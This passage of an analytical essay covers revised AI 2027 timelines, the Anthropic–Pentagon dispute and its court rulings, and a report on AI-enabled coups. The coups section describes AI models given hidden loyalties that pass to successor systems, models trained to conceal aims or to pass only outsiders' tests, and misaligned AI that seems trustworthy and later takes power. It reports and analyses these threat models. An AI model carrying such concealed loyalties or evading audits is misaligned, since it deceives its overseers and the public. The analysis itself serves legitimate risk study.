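Kokotajlo and colleagues state in two appendices that the slowdown ending isn't a recommendation. They prefer slowing down to racing but don't endorse many of the choices that follow. They call the ending their best guess at how people might muddle through, with luck, intense technical work and "virtuous people winning power struggles". They say many people, most notably at Anthropic and OpenAI, seem to be aiming for something like it, and they invite the companies to write their own scenario. Anthropic's *2028*, published 13 months later, doesn't explain who would give the AI its orders.

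In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan asked Lifland, a member of the AI 2027 team, whether humanity gets luckier than it should at several points in the good ending. Lifland agreed that it does. In that ending, OpenBrain has only a few months to make its AI safe and can't be confident that it has succeeded. Lifland said the team had tried for some time to write a more robust ending, in which solving alignment took longer, but couldn't make the geopolitics realistic. They kept the lucky version partly because a single ending would have made them look more certain of disaster than they were.

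Lifland was talking mainly about alignment and the race with China, but the political outcome also depends on luck. The committee must include enough decent or frightened people, and they must win each argument. Most writers who rely on the premise take a stable American democracy for granted. Kokotajlo and colleagues more honestly, and more worryingly, count it among the things that have to go right.

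Their dates have moved both earlier and later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that 2027 was only the year they thought most likely, although press reports often describe them as having been sure of it. At publication, Kokotajlo gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2028, but by January 2026 that median date had slipped to December 2030. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable predictions was about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. By August the estimate was 70 to 90 percent, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

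The forecast changed sharply in November. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from this that AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

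The American lead in the scenario depends on these dates. By the group's own analysis, the United States would have almost no lead if AGI arrived in December 2030 and export controls were weak. If AGI arrives in 2027, the United States has a lead, but its institutions have very little time to prepare, and the decisive months come before the next presidential election, as they do in the story.

The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* found no sign by August that China had merged its AI companies into one project, as it does in the scenario in mid-2026. Without that merger, China should find it harder to keep up, and an American committee would have less reason to fear a pause. But Lifland and colleagues warn that China could probably steal the recipe for the crucial model, and perhaps the model itself. They want the whole industry to pause and governments to then reach an international agreement,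 which the group had set out in *AI 2040*.

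## The Pentagon dispute and the gap between democratic government and democratic outcomes

In *AI 2027*, the White House amends a contract to settle who will command superintelligence, and Congress has almost no part in it. A real contract dispute began in early 2026, when the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to remove its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The government then declared the company a national security risk and told every federal agency to stop using its technology.

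The dispute tests claim 4, that control by democracies brings democratic outcomes. An elected government and a company from the leading democracy each said it was defending democracy, but they wanted opposite things.

### From a contract clause to a blacklist

Neither side disputes most of the facts, which Judge Rita Lin set out in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon's terms had always contained the two limits, though they allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. While those terms were in force, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

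That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, traded draft wording by email from December until early March. On 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

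Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's worries understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners and other agencies, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

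Amodei refused a day before the deadline. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential.

On the afternoon of the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. He accused the company of trying to make the military obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone who does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon.

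The paperwork came afterwards. Michael dated his four-page justification 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here." The official letter that reached Anthropic that day was much narrower than Hegseth's post. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said the letter affected customers only where they used Claude directly in Pentagon contracts, and he apologised for the tone of his leaked internal message attacking the department and OpenAI.

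### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. It won in California and lost in Washington.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk the law covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
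| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the government, 25 September, by two votes to one |
| Why the government acted, according to the judges | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one before the penalty | One afterwards was enough |

Lin froze the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them in August. She relied heavily on Michael's memo, which cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason its risk level had risen. The government also hadn't behaved as if it feared sabotage. It had considered compelling Anthropic to supply Claude and kept negotiating after the ban, and by April the National Security Agency was reportedly deploying the company's new Mythos model. The evidence showed that Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, or alter or shut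 down a model once the department has it, although Michael had warned of hidden backdoors. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect.

The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, had refused in April to suspend the other designation. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the judges expected Anthropic to suffer some irreparable harm. But according to Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed the "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military gets its AI while the country was at war with Iran.

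Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the September opinion. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that they didn't matter, because the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and the department can't keep using an old one forever. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read "manipulate" alongside nearby words in the statute, such as "sabotage". She concluded that it meant deceptive and subversive acts, and that a supplier openly enforcing its published terms commits neither.

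The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so the two courts' rulings on the statutes are compatible. But the courts disagree about motive. Both examined the same few weeks, and Lin saw retaliation for speech while Katsas saw a failed negotiation.

By 11 September, the Pentagon had nearly finished replacing Claude in its classified work, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and its petition was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant the rehearing, because since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases.

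### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The government's case begins with accountability. Americans elect the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress, which makes the laws those forces must obey. Voters who dislike how the military uses AI can replace both, but they can't replace Dario Amodei. When Hegseth announced the ban, he wrote that the president and the American people would determine the military's destiny, "not unelected tech executives".

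The department was asking only for lawful uses, so Anthropic's limits affected only uses that Congress had allowed, or at least hadn't forbidden. By restricting those uses, the company was in effect adding to the law. Even if its two additions are wise, another supplier's might not be. If the owner of another AI company opposed the defence of Taiwan and wrote that into the terms of use, many people who sided with Anthropic would want the Pentagon to insist on its lawful-use clause.

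Contract limits could also cause trouble in the field, where an officer might have minutes to decide whether an operation counted as "mass" surveillance or a weapon as "fully" autonomous. Michael told the California court that Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the department would need to phone the company in real time to get an exception. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. According to press reports in the court record, the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president on 3 January. Michael took the question as a sign that the company might one day disable its software. Anthropic called this a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the department before the ban that he did not object to that use.

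In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defended the department on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepted Lin's view that invoking "national security" can't end judicial review, and that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. But he thought she gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the military depends on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses.

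Anthropic agreed with much of this. Amodei wrote that the department makes military decisions and that his company had never objected to a particular operation. As he saw it, Anthropic was declining to sell its product for two purposes. The department could buy from another supplier, and he offered to help it switch.

He objected to the word "lawful". The loophole for purchased data lets agencies buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and he thinks this is legal only because the law hasn't caught up with AI. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was mostly technical. He thinks they may prove critical to national defence, but that today's models are too unreliable to run them. He had offered to work with the department on reliability, but it hadn't accepted.

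The Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the limits wouldn't have prevented anything the department planned to do, and Anthropic would have lost little by dropping them. Both sides presumably cared about how a later secretary might want to use Claude in a future war.

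The government is persuasive on who should make military decisions, and its argument fully justifies buying from another company, which Lin said the department was free to do. The argument does much less to justify the blacklist, because stopping the housing finance regulator from using Claude, or a defence contractor from using it in unrelated work, did nothing for the chain of command. "Lawful" is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the executive's own lawyers are the first to interpret it, and a secret programme may never come before a judge.

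A different weakness of Anthropic's position is that nobody outside the company chose those two limits. Anthropic had given up most of its other restrictions during the talks, and it could have given up these too.

### What "democratic" can mean

Both sides could claim to be defending democracy because the word has several meanings. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley distinguishes two. Pluralist democracy gives people with very different beliefs some control over how they are governed, including chances to block decisions, and stops any group from imposing its idea of a good life on the rest. Homogenizing democracy tries to find out what the good majority believes and makes everyone live by it. Masley imagines a town that is 80 percent Catholic and 10 percent Muslim. If the whole town votes on every new building, the Muslims will probably never get a mosque, even on land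 they have bought.

Masley criticizes people who say that "no one is asking for" data centres, although about a quarter of Americans say they use chatbots daily. But the distinction also fits the Pentagon dispute. Trump expressed the homogenizing idea when he wrote that "WE will decide the fate of our Country" and cast Anthropic as a radical outsider. A pluralist could defend the company's refusal as one of the blocking points that a free society needs. That defence is a little strained, since Anthropic is among the fastest-growing companies in history and Masley also worries about AI companies gathering too much power.

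Claim 4 is about whether the people affected have a real say and can reverse decisions, which differs slightly from both meanings. Critics of the premise argue that a country can hold free elections without giving them this power, because companies make the important choices, secrecy keeps the public out, foreigners have no vote, and politicians and lobbyists use the race with China to defeat regulation.

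### Choices that nobody voted on

Povolny (2025) gives a small example of corporate choice in the Tech Policy Press article *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*. DeepSeek's R1 wouldn't discuss Tiananmen Square. In January 2025, Google's Gemini listed Xi Jinping's human rights abuses but refused similar questions about Benjamin Netanyahu, and it later stopped answering questions about any political figure. Google's users had no more say in this than DeepSeek's did, but they could read about it, complain, or switch to a competitor with a different policy.

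Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders are more concerned with money. Schneier argues in *Is AI Good for Democracy?* that AI sets off small arms races across society and that the companies profit whichever side is ahead. One of these races directly affects citizens' say in government. In 2017, broadband companies orchestrated millions of fraudulent public comments against internet regulation, and a 19-year-old student submitted millions in favor of it. According to a 2025 estimate, people were already using AI to help write a fifth of public submissions to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Officials now need AI to read all the submissions they receive, and they may also use it to ignore them.

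In *Fighting for Democracy Amid the AI Race*, an Open Markets Institute paper, von Thun and Stienon warn that governments rushing to build up national AI industries to win the race may leave a few companies in control of critical technology. They argue that industrial policy should instead strengthen democratic control of the economy.

Giving the public a say is hard even when a company wants to do it. Masley quotes an interview with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, about an ethics board at Google. After two years of preparation, Google appointed nine outsiders, who had no legal power to block anything. Activists demanded the removal of one member, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, because of remarks she had made about gay and transgender people. Members resigned, and the board collapsed within about a week. Google's parent company then backed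 away from a plan to make DeepMind more independent. Suleyman pointed out that large minorities of Americans share views like hers. A board that represented the American public would have many such members, and one that represented the world's public would have many more.

In the Pentagon dispute, a usage policy that Anthropic wrote was one of the few barriers to using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. Voters had no part in the company's decision not to change the policy, or in the department's decision to respond by turning to suppliers that, by Hegseth's account, had no such concerns.

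They also knew little about it at first. Michael and Amodei negotiated in private, and the early news coverage relied on unnamed people familiar with the talks. Anthropic saw the documents behind its designation only after it sued. Defence always involves some secrecy, and democracies usually deal with that by informing legislators. Hegseth wrote to the relevant committees in Congress, but his letters didn't describe any milder measures the department had considered, and Lin found no sign of any such measures elsewhere in the record.

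In Michael's memo, the government counted Anthropic's public statements against the company. Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract purely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the lawyer wouldn't answer yes or no. If companies learn from this to keep such disagreements quiet, the public will know less about the next one. In a brief supporting Anthropic, 38 people who work in AI warned of this silencing effect on professional debate.

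The two sides hardly differed for people abroad. Anthropic's limit on surveillance protects Americans, and Amodei supports the use of AI for lawful foreign intelligence. If the company had won everything it asked for, people in Venezuela or Germany would have had no more say over American AI than before. The limit on autonomous weapons offers foreigners more protection, since such weapons would most often target them. But that limit would probably last only until the weapons were reliable and had proper oversight, and Americans would decide when they met those conditions.

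No state lets foreigners vote on its defence, so this is partly a complaint about states in general. It applies more strongly to the premise because the coalition would have a lasting advantage over everyone else, who would have to rely on its goodwill.

### "Beat China" as an argument against regulation

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the use of China in American lobbying back to 2018. That year, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about the misuse of Facebook users' data, he warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that one could "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

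The clearest case is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. In 2025 the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, made a similar argument against state AI laws in general. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice to the Trump administration on the AI Action Plan, and used this argument to defend looser copyright rules for training data, among other proposals. A political fund launched by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour AI and to oppose policies that would help China win.

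People also cite the race with China to argue for contradictory policies, so wanting to win it isn't enough to decide between them. Anthropic wants strict controls on chip exports so that China falls behind. Nvidia, and David Sacks when he advised the White House on AI, wanted to sell chips abroad so that the world, including China, would depend on American technology.

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, published in Lawfare, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that AI is not a race because it has no finish line. A country could win for good only by conquering or permanently disabling its rival. If officials intend this, they write, democratic accountability requires them to say so openly. Otherwise, any lead is temporary, because discoveries leak. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 without explaining how it worked, but competitors learned from its success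 that the approach was worth pursuing. DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later.

Arbel and Tokson do think an American lead is worth having. They compare it to a lead in any other industry, where governments weigh a rule's benefits against its drawbacks, as they do for medicines and cars. Their argument is weakest on AI that improves itself, which could turn a small lead into a lasting one. They doubt this will happen, because returns usually diminish and chips and electricity would become the bottleneck. They wrote in May, before the AI 2027 team brought its forecasts forward in November. That change makes both a lasting lead and an accident caused by haste somewhat more plausible.

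It is hard to measure how far this rhetoric defeats the public's wishes. Masley notes that Americans think AI is more likely to make society worse, but that more of them say it helps than hurts for most of the things they use it for. Neither finding shows that the public wants a particular law. The California legislators who passed SB 1047 and the governor who vetoed it were all elected. The rhetoric also doesn't always work. Lobbyists invoked China to promote a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate removed the ban from a budget bill in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1.

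The Pentagon dispute shows a subtler problem, because both sides believed in the AI race. Hegseth had argued that "speed wins", and that moving too slowly was riskier than using AI imperfectly aligned with human intentions. Amodei opened his refusal by stressing the importance of using AI to defeat autocracies. He had spent years telling Washington that democracies urgently needed AI-powered armed forces, and now had to explain why the Pentagon should accept any limits.

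### Whether a democracy corrects its mistakes

Defenders of the premise can reply that elections, courts and a free press allow a democracy to correct its mistakes. In February 2025, Povolny considered a version of this argument, that it is better for AI to be developed in the West because people there can go to court. She had doubts because Trump was threatening to ignore federal judges.

Anthropic's lawsuit against the government achieved a good deal. The company had an injunction within 17 days of suing, and the government appealed but didn't ask for an emergency stay. Employees of OpenAI and Google, Anthropic's competitors, filed a brief supporting it, as did 149 former judges. The government had to defend its reasoning in public, and under questioning it gave up the core of its technical case.

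But the correction has been slow and incomplete. The designation under the 2018 law still stands, and even if the full appeals court strikes it down, the Pentagon's classified work will already have moved to other suppliers. Henderson warned that whichever company replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its rehearing petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. If the ruling survives, a supplier's refusal will be a much weaker check than it was in February.

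The courts also decided only whether officials had followed the law when they punished a supplier, not whether the government should use AI for mass surveillance or let it fire weapons unaided. Even Lin's order leaves the department free to get unrestricted models from another company, so the uses of AI that Anthropic objected to could go ahead even if it won every appeal.

The other reply is that critics compare American AI with an ideal when they should compare it with an authoritarian lead. This is a strong reply to anyone indifferent to which country leads. It is hard to imagine a Chinese laboratory publicly refusing the People's Liberation Army, let alone suing it and winning the first round in court. Foreigners would have no vote under a Chinese lead either, and they would probably learn less about what the leading models were doing.

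But officials rarely face that choice. A legislator voting on a testing law is choosing between an American lead with the law and an American lead without it. China is relevant only if the law would make the country lose its lead, and someone has to show that it would. Nobody showed this in the Pentagon's case. As far as Amodei knew, the two limits had never slowed the armed forces' adoption of Claude. The ban, however, deprived them of a model whose capabilities Hegseth had called exquisite.

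The dispute is awkward for the critics too. Their main complaint about AI companies is that nobody elected them, and Hegseth said the same about Anthropic. Anyone who wants elected governments to control these companies has to explain why Anthropic was entitled to refuse. One consistent answer is that a law should set limits for both the Pentagon and its suppliers, and that a company's refusal is a poor substitute until there is one. Schneier and Sanders suggest that democracies can resist concentrated power through antitrust rules, human rights protections and public alternatives to corporate AI, most of which also need legislation. On surveillance, Congress could start by closing the loophole for purchased data.

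## AI-enabled coups in the leading democracy

Anthropic's refusal mattered because the Pentagon needed someone to supply the model. Rulers depend on soldiers, officials and workers in much the same way. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe how one person or a small group could take over a state once AI can do these people's jobs. They think this could happen even in an established democracy. Claim 3, that the leading democracies stay democracies, would then fail even though the lead in AI remained.

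The report is a warning rather than a forecast. Davidson and his co-authors make no claim about how many powerful people would attempt a coup, and they think the most likely culprit would start out wanting only a moderate amount of power. They have in mind AI far more capable than the models available when they published in April 2025. It outperforms the best human experts at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and it runs in huge numbers. By 2030 the largest AI company might have enough chips to perform 10²³ operations a second, while estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computation as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between a million and 10 billion copies at once. They lean towards the upper end of that range.

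### Three ways to do without other people's consent

An AI workforce that obeys whoever holds office is the most open of the report's three risk factors, since nobody has to conspire to create one. Today's military systems follow instructions and leave human operators to check that an order is legal, and officials might keep that default for machines that replace the operators. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said that current American law might allow robot soldiers that obey only the president, because the president is commander-in-chief. He thinks this would violate the spirit of the Constitution, but its text makes no exception for robot armies. Generals may be reluctant to trust the alternative, a machine that judges orders for itself and sometimes refuses them. In a war or an emergency, the government might not stop to decide between the two.

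AI could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve its users while working for somebody else, most likely an executive at the company that built it. Once AI systems do most of the work of developing their successors, each generation could pass the loyalty to the next until it reached systems the government relied on. Researchers have already trained models to conceal their aims, but Davidson and colleagues considered these deceptions basic and easy to discover. They thought that in 2025 it would be very difficult to give a prominent model a hidden loyalty without anyone noticing. Whether that remains true depends on how fast detection improves and whether auditors have AI as good as the company's.

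The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to the strongest systems, since people with equally good AI could keep one another in check. There may be fewer leading developers as costs rise, and fewer people inside each may have full access. Davidson and colleagues expect companies to keep the most dangerous abilities from the public and perhaps from some of their own staff, and researchers will no longer need access if AI does the research. When their report appeared, companies had no duty to disclose what their internal models could do, so a handful of people could have had much better AI than anyone outside realised.

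Each risk factor makes the others worse. For example, a president with the only superhuman political adviser could more easily persuade Congress and the armed forces to accept AI that answers to the president.

### Who could refuse, and what AI changes

Davidson draws much of his account of ordinary coups from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side, so each acts on what he expects the others to do. This protects old democracies, where every soldier expects the rest to stay loyal to the constitution. It also explains how a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power elsewhere, when everyone else stood aside. Automated forces have no such expectations to overcome, because their actions depend on who controls their instructions.

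| Path | Who could refuse until now | What advanced AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| Military coup | Soldiers and officers | Machines make up enough of the armed forces that their human colleagues' refusal no longer decides the outcome |
| Privately built force | Engineers, factory workers and suppliers, any of whom could also alert the authorities | AI does the design and manufacturing, so very few people need to know |
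| Backsliding by an elected leader | Officials, party allies, judges and voters | Loyal AI replaces officials, and the leader gets better political advice than any opponent |

The privately built force is the most speculative of these. A company would need a near-monopoly on advanced AI and a large industrial base, and the historical precedents are poor. Davidson mentioned the American fruit company behind a coup in a "banana republic", but that company got soldiers to act rather than replacing them.

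Backsliding has far more precedents. Davidson gave AXRP the example of Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy for decades that most observers considered authoritarian by 2020, and he noted that many commentators see a similar process in the United States. He calls the end of such a process an executive coup, although it may have no single decisive day. AI would help a leader do this even if the army had no robots. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could enforce every minor law, but only against opponents. Voters could also lose their leverage without anyone intending it, but Davidson and colleagues are concerned with deliberate seizures of power.

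AI would also help a ruler keep power after a coup. Davidson recalled a military government in Ghana that gave up power because so much of society was dissatisfied with its rule. That government needed other people to keep the country running. A ruler with enough AI wouldn't, so strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their force. The ruler could also eventually dispense with the allies who had helped in the coup.

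### Why a longer lead raises the prize

Someone who seized the United States today would still face strong rivals, since no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, according to 80,000 Hours. Davidson and colleagues think very rapid AI progress could give one country extreme dominance over all the others. The leaders of a coup in that country could then take effective control of the rest of the world, perhaps permanently. Anyone seeking world power might therefore do best to seize the leading country first. Rose Hadshar, a co-author, has since described for 80,000 Hours a version in which the executives of a single AI company dominate the United States and eventually the world.

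*Situational Awareness* and *Machines of Loving Grace* both recommend a commanding democratic lead as protection against dictatorship. If Davidson and colleagues are right, the same lead makes the White House, or the leading company's head office, the most valuable target in the world for a coup. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns of "snap coups" because whoever controlled a superintelligence could subvert any existing political or military authority and forcibly stop every other AI programme.

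The prize could grow even if the lead in months stayed the same. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers super-exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. A fixed head start in time then gives the leader a growing proportional advantage in capability, even if both sides follow the same path. As an illustration, suppose a country's AI capability is inversely proportional to the number of months it has left before some limit, and a rival follows seven months behind. When the leader has *m* months left, it is (*m* + 7)/*m* times as capable as the rival. The leader is 12 percent more capable with five years left, twice as capable with seven months left, and eight times as capable with one month left. Under ordinary exponential growth, the ratio would never change. Real growth would slow before reaching the limit, and the size of the prize depends on how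 late that happens.

A coup would also change how the leading country treated everyone else. Davidson doubts that a democratic United States would exploit its lead as fully as it could. American companies would compete to sell AI abroad, which would keep prices down, and many influential Americans believe in trade and are friendly towards other democracies. A dictator could order the companies to charge foreigners the most they would pay. Claim 4, on democratic outcomes, therefore depends partly on claim 3, even for people who cannot vote in American elections.

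A narrow lead is still unsafe. Davidson and colleagues expect competition to push armed forces into adopting autonomous systems before anyone has developed proper safeguards, and they fear that officials under pressure will dismiss the danger of a coup as theoretical. Fear of foreign spies is also a good excuse for letting fewer people see the strongest models. A government with a comfortable lead could move more slowly and be more open, as Anthropic hopes.

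These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different gaps. The foreign gap, between countries, determines how much a usurper would gain abroad and how hurried the government feels. The domestic gap, between the few people in the leading country with the best AI and everyone else there, determines how easily someone could seize power. If three equally strong American companies were all two years ahead of China, the foreign gap would be large and the domestic gap small. Export controls on chips can widen the foreign gap without changing the domestic one, but merging the companies into one project could widen both.

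### One project or several

Aschenbrenner expected the government to merge the leading AI projects, and in *AI 2027* the president does so to protect the American lead. Davidson and colleagues advise governments against such a merger unless it is needed to reduce other risks. A single project would understand hidden loyalties far better than any outside auditor, so nobody could reliably check its models. With no competitors for customers, it would have less reason to share its best systems. The government and the army would also depend on one supplier, so one flaw or betrayal could affect everything they used.

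Davidson thinks that having even two independent companies would remove much of this danger. Each could use its own AI to inspect the other's models, and the armed forces could run one company's system while giving the other's the ability to shut it down. If one system had a hidden loyalty, that would be little reason to suspect that the other shared it.

The case for a single project is that it could end the race between American companies, spend more on safety and guard its models better. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* also argues on grounds of legitimacy that corporate governance was not designed to control political power. By default, a company's AI would answer either to the chief executive, which would make autocracy likely, or to the company's governing structure, which would still give the largest shareholders enormous power. A government-led project would at least start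 with institutions designed to control political power.

Davidson partly agrees. Because AI companies currently face so few constraints, he thinks a carefully designed central project could make a coup less likely than it is now. He would still prefer several companies under strict regulation. Careful design also takes time, and governments would probably create a central project in a hurry because a rival was catching up.

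Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, points out that keeping several companies level tightens the race, leaving each less time to make sure its AI is under control. She also doubts that anyone could engineer such a balance precisely. The top American companies have been within a few months of one another for the past couple of years, but if AI greatly accelerates research, a gap of a few months could leave one company vastly ahead. The police and the army might then have to rely on that company's AI for protection from the same AI.

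### Objections to the warning

Soldiers and other elites staged more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but hardly any were in mature democracies. A long democratic history doesn't fully protect a country, though. The Chilean coup of September 1973 ended 46 years of democratic rule, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), and came only six months after the governing coalition won 44 percent of the vote in congressional elections. But Chile was much poorer than today's leading democracies, and it is only one exception to the general pattern.

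Davidson accepts the historical pattern but thinks it will stop being a good guide, because it depends on soldiers' loyalty and nobody knows whether automated forces would behave similarly. This argument shows that the historical record can't rule out an AI-enabled coup, but it doesn't show that one is likely.

#### Whether the armed forces would stand in the way

In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026), Jake Steckler argues that hard power is much more difficult to seize than many people in AI safety suppose. Steckler has commanded a company responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones and other equipment. The American armed forces have over two million troops, and their equipment is mostly locked up, offline and operated by human crews. Even most of the drones that the military calls "AI-enabled" have pilots. The military is also slow to replace old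 technology. Some cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019.

Steckler is arguing against a scenario in which a rogue AI overthrows the government, but most of these facts also make a coup less likely by a human who needs an automated army. They suggest that soldiers will still be able to refuse to take part in a coup for many years. They are weaker evidence against a coup by a president, who already commands the forces and can openly order their automation, and almost no evidence against a leader taking power through courts, agencies and elections. Davidson and colleagues would add that only part of the military needs to change, and that millions of AI researchers could speed up weapons development enormously.

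The slow pace of military modernisation reassures Steckler, but believers in the AI race want to speed it up. Amodei's entente strategy uses a lead in AI to gain military superiority, and Hegseth argued that "speed wins". If they succeed, removing the obstacles to modernisation will also remove those that hinder a coup.

#### Whether misaligned AI is the greater danger

Many AI safety researchers worry more about AI taking power for itself than about people using AI to stage a coup. Davidson agrees that AI takeover is the more important danger, and told AXRP that he would rank coups second, ahead of AI-enabled bioterrorism and cyberattacks. But he thinks an additional person could do more good working on coup risk, because so few people work on it.

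He also argues that the two dangers can coexist. Aligned AI does what the people in charge want, which is what a usurper needs. Misaligned AI that seemed trustworthy could help someone seize a country and then take it from them. Only obviously misaligned AI would deter a sensible plotter.

Daniel Filan, the host, thought this last point might restrain companies. An executive who had built AI that could hide its loyalty from the world would have to wonder whether it was also hiding something from him. Davidson was mostly unconvinced, because a company could have better tests than outsiders do and could train the AI to pass only the outsiders' tests. He conceded that a company already worried about misalignment might hesitate to spread the AI quickly through the government and the army, as a plotter would need to, but he doesn't expect companies to be very worried.

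### How likely Davidson thinks a coup is

Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10 percent, roughly the same as his figure for AI takeover, and called the number "very made up". He thinks several of the conditions for a coup are fairly likely: that a very small number of companies will develop superintelligence, that the government could take control of it if it tried, and that company leaders will use AI to increase their influence at least a little.

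The less likely steps are that somebody decides to do something outrageous and that the plan then works. Davidson suggested about 40 percent for each of two such steps, which gives 16 percent for both. The likelier conditions would need a combined probability of about 63 percent to bring this down to 10 percent. While explaining the 10 percent figure, he wondered whether it should be higher, since either a president or a company leader could carry out a coup. If these two routes were independent and each had a 10 percent chance, the chance of a coup by at least one of them would be 19 percent.

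A president wouldn't have to hide much, because he could claim a legitimate reason for each step. A company leader would need the model's loyalty to stay hidden from employees, auditors and the military, possibly for years, because someone might later test a stored copy of the model with better methods. The loyalty would also have to survive in hundreds of different military systems that the company's AI had helped to design.

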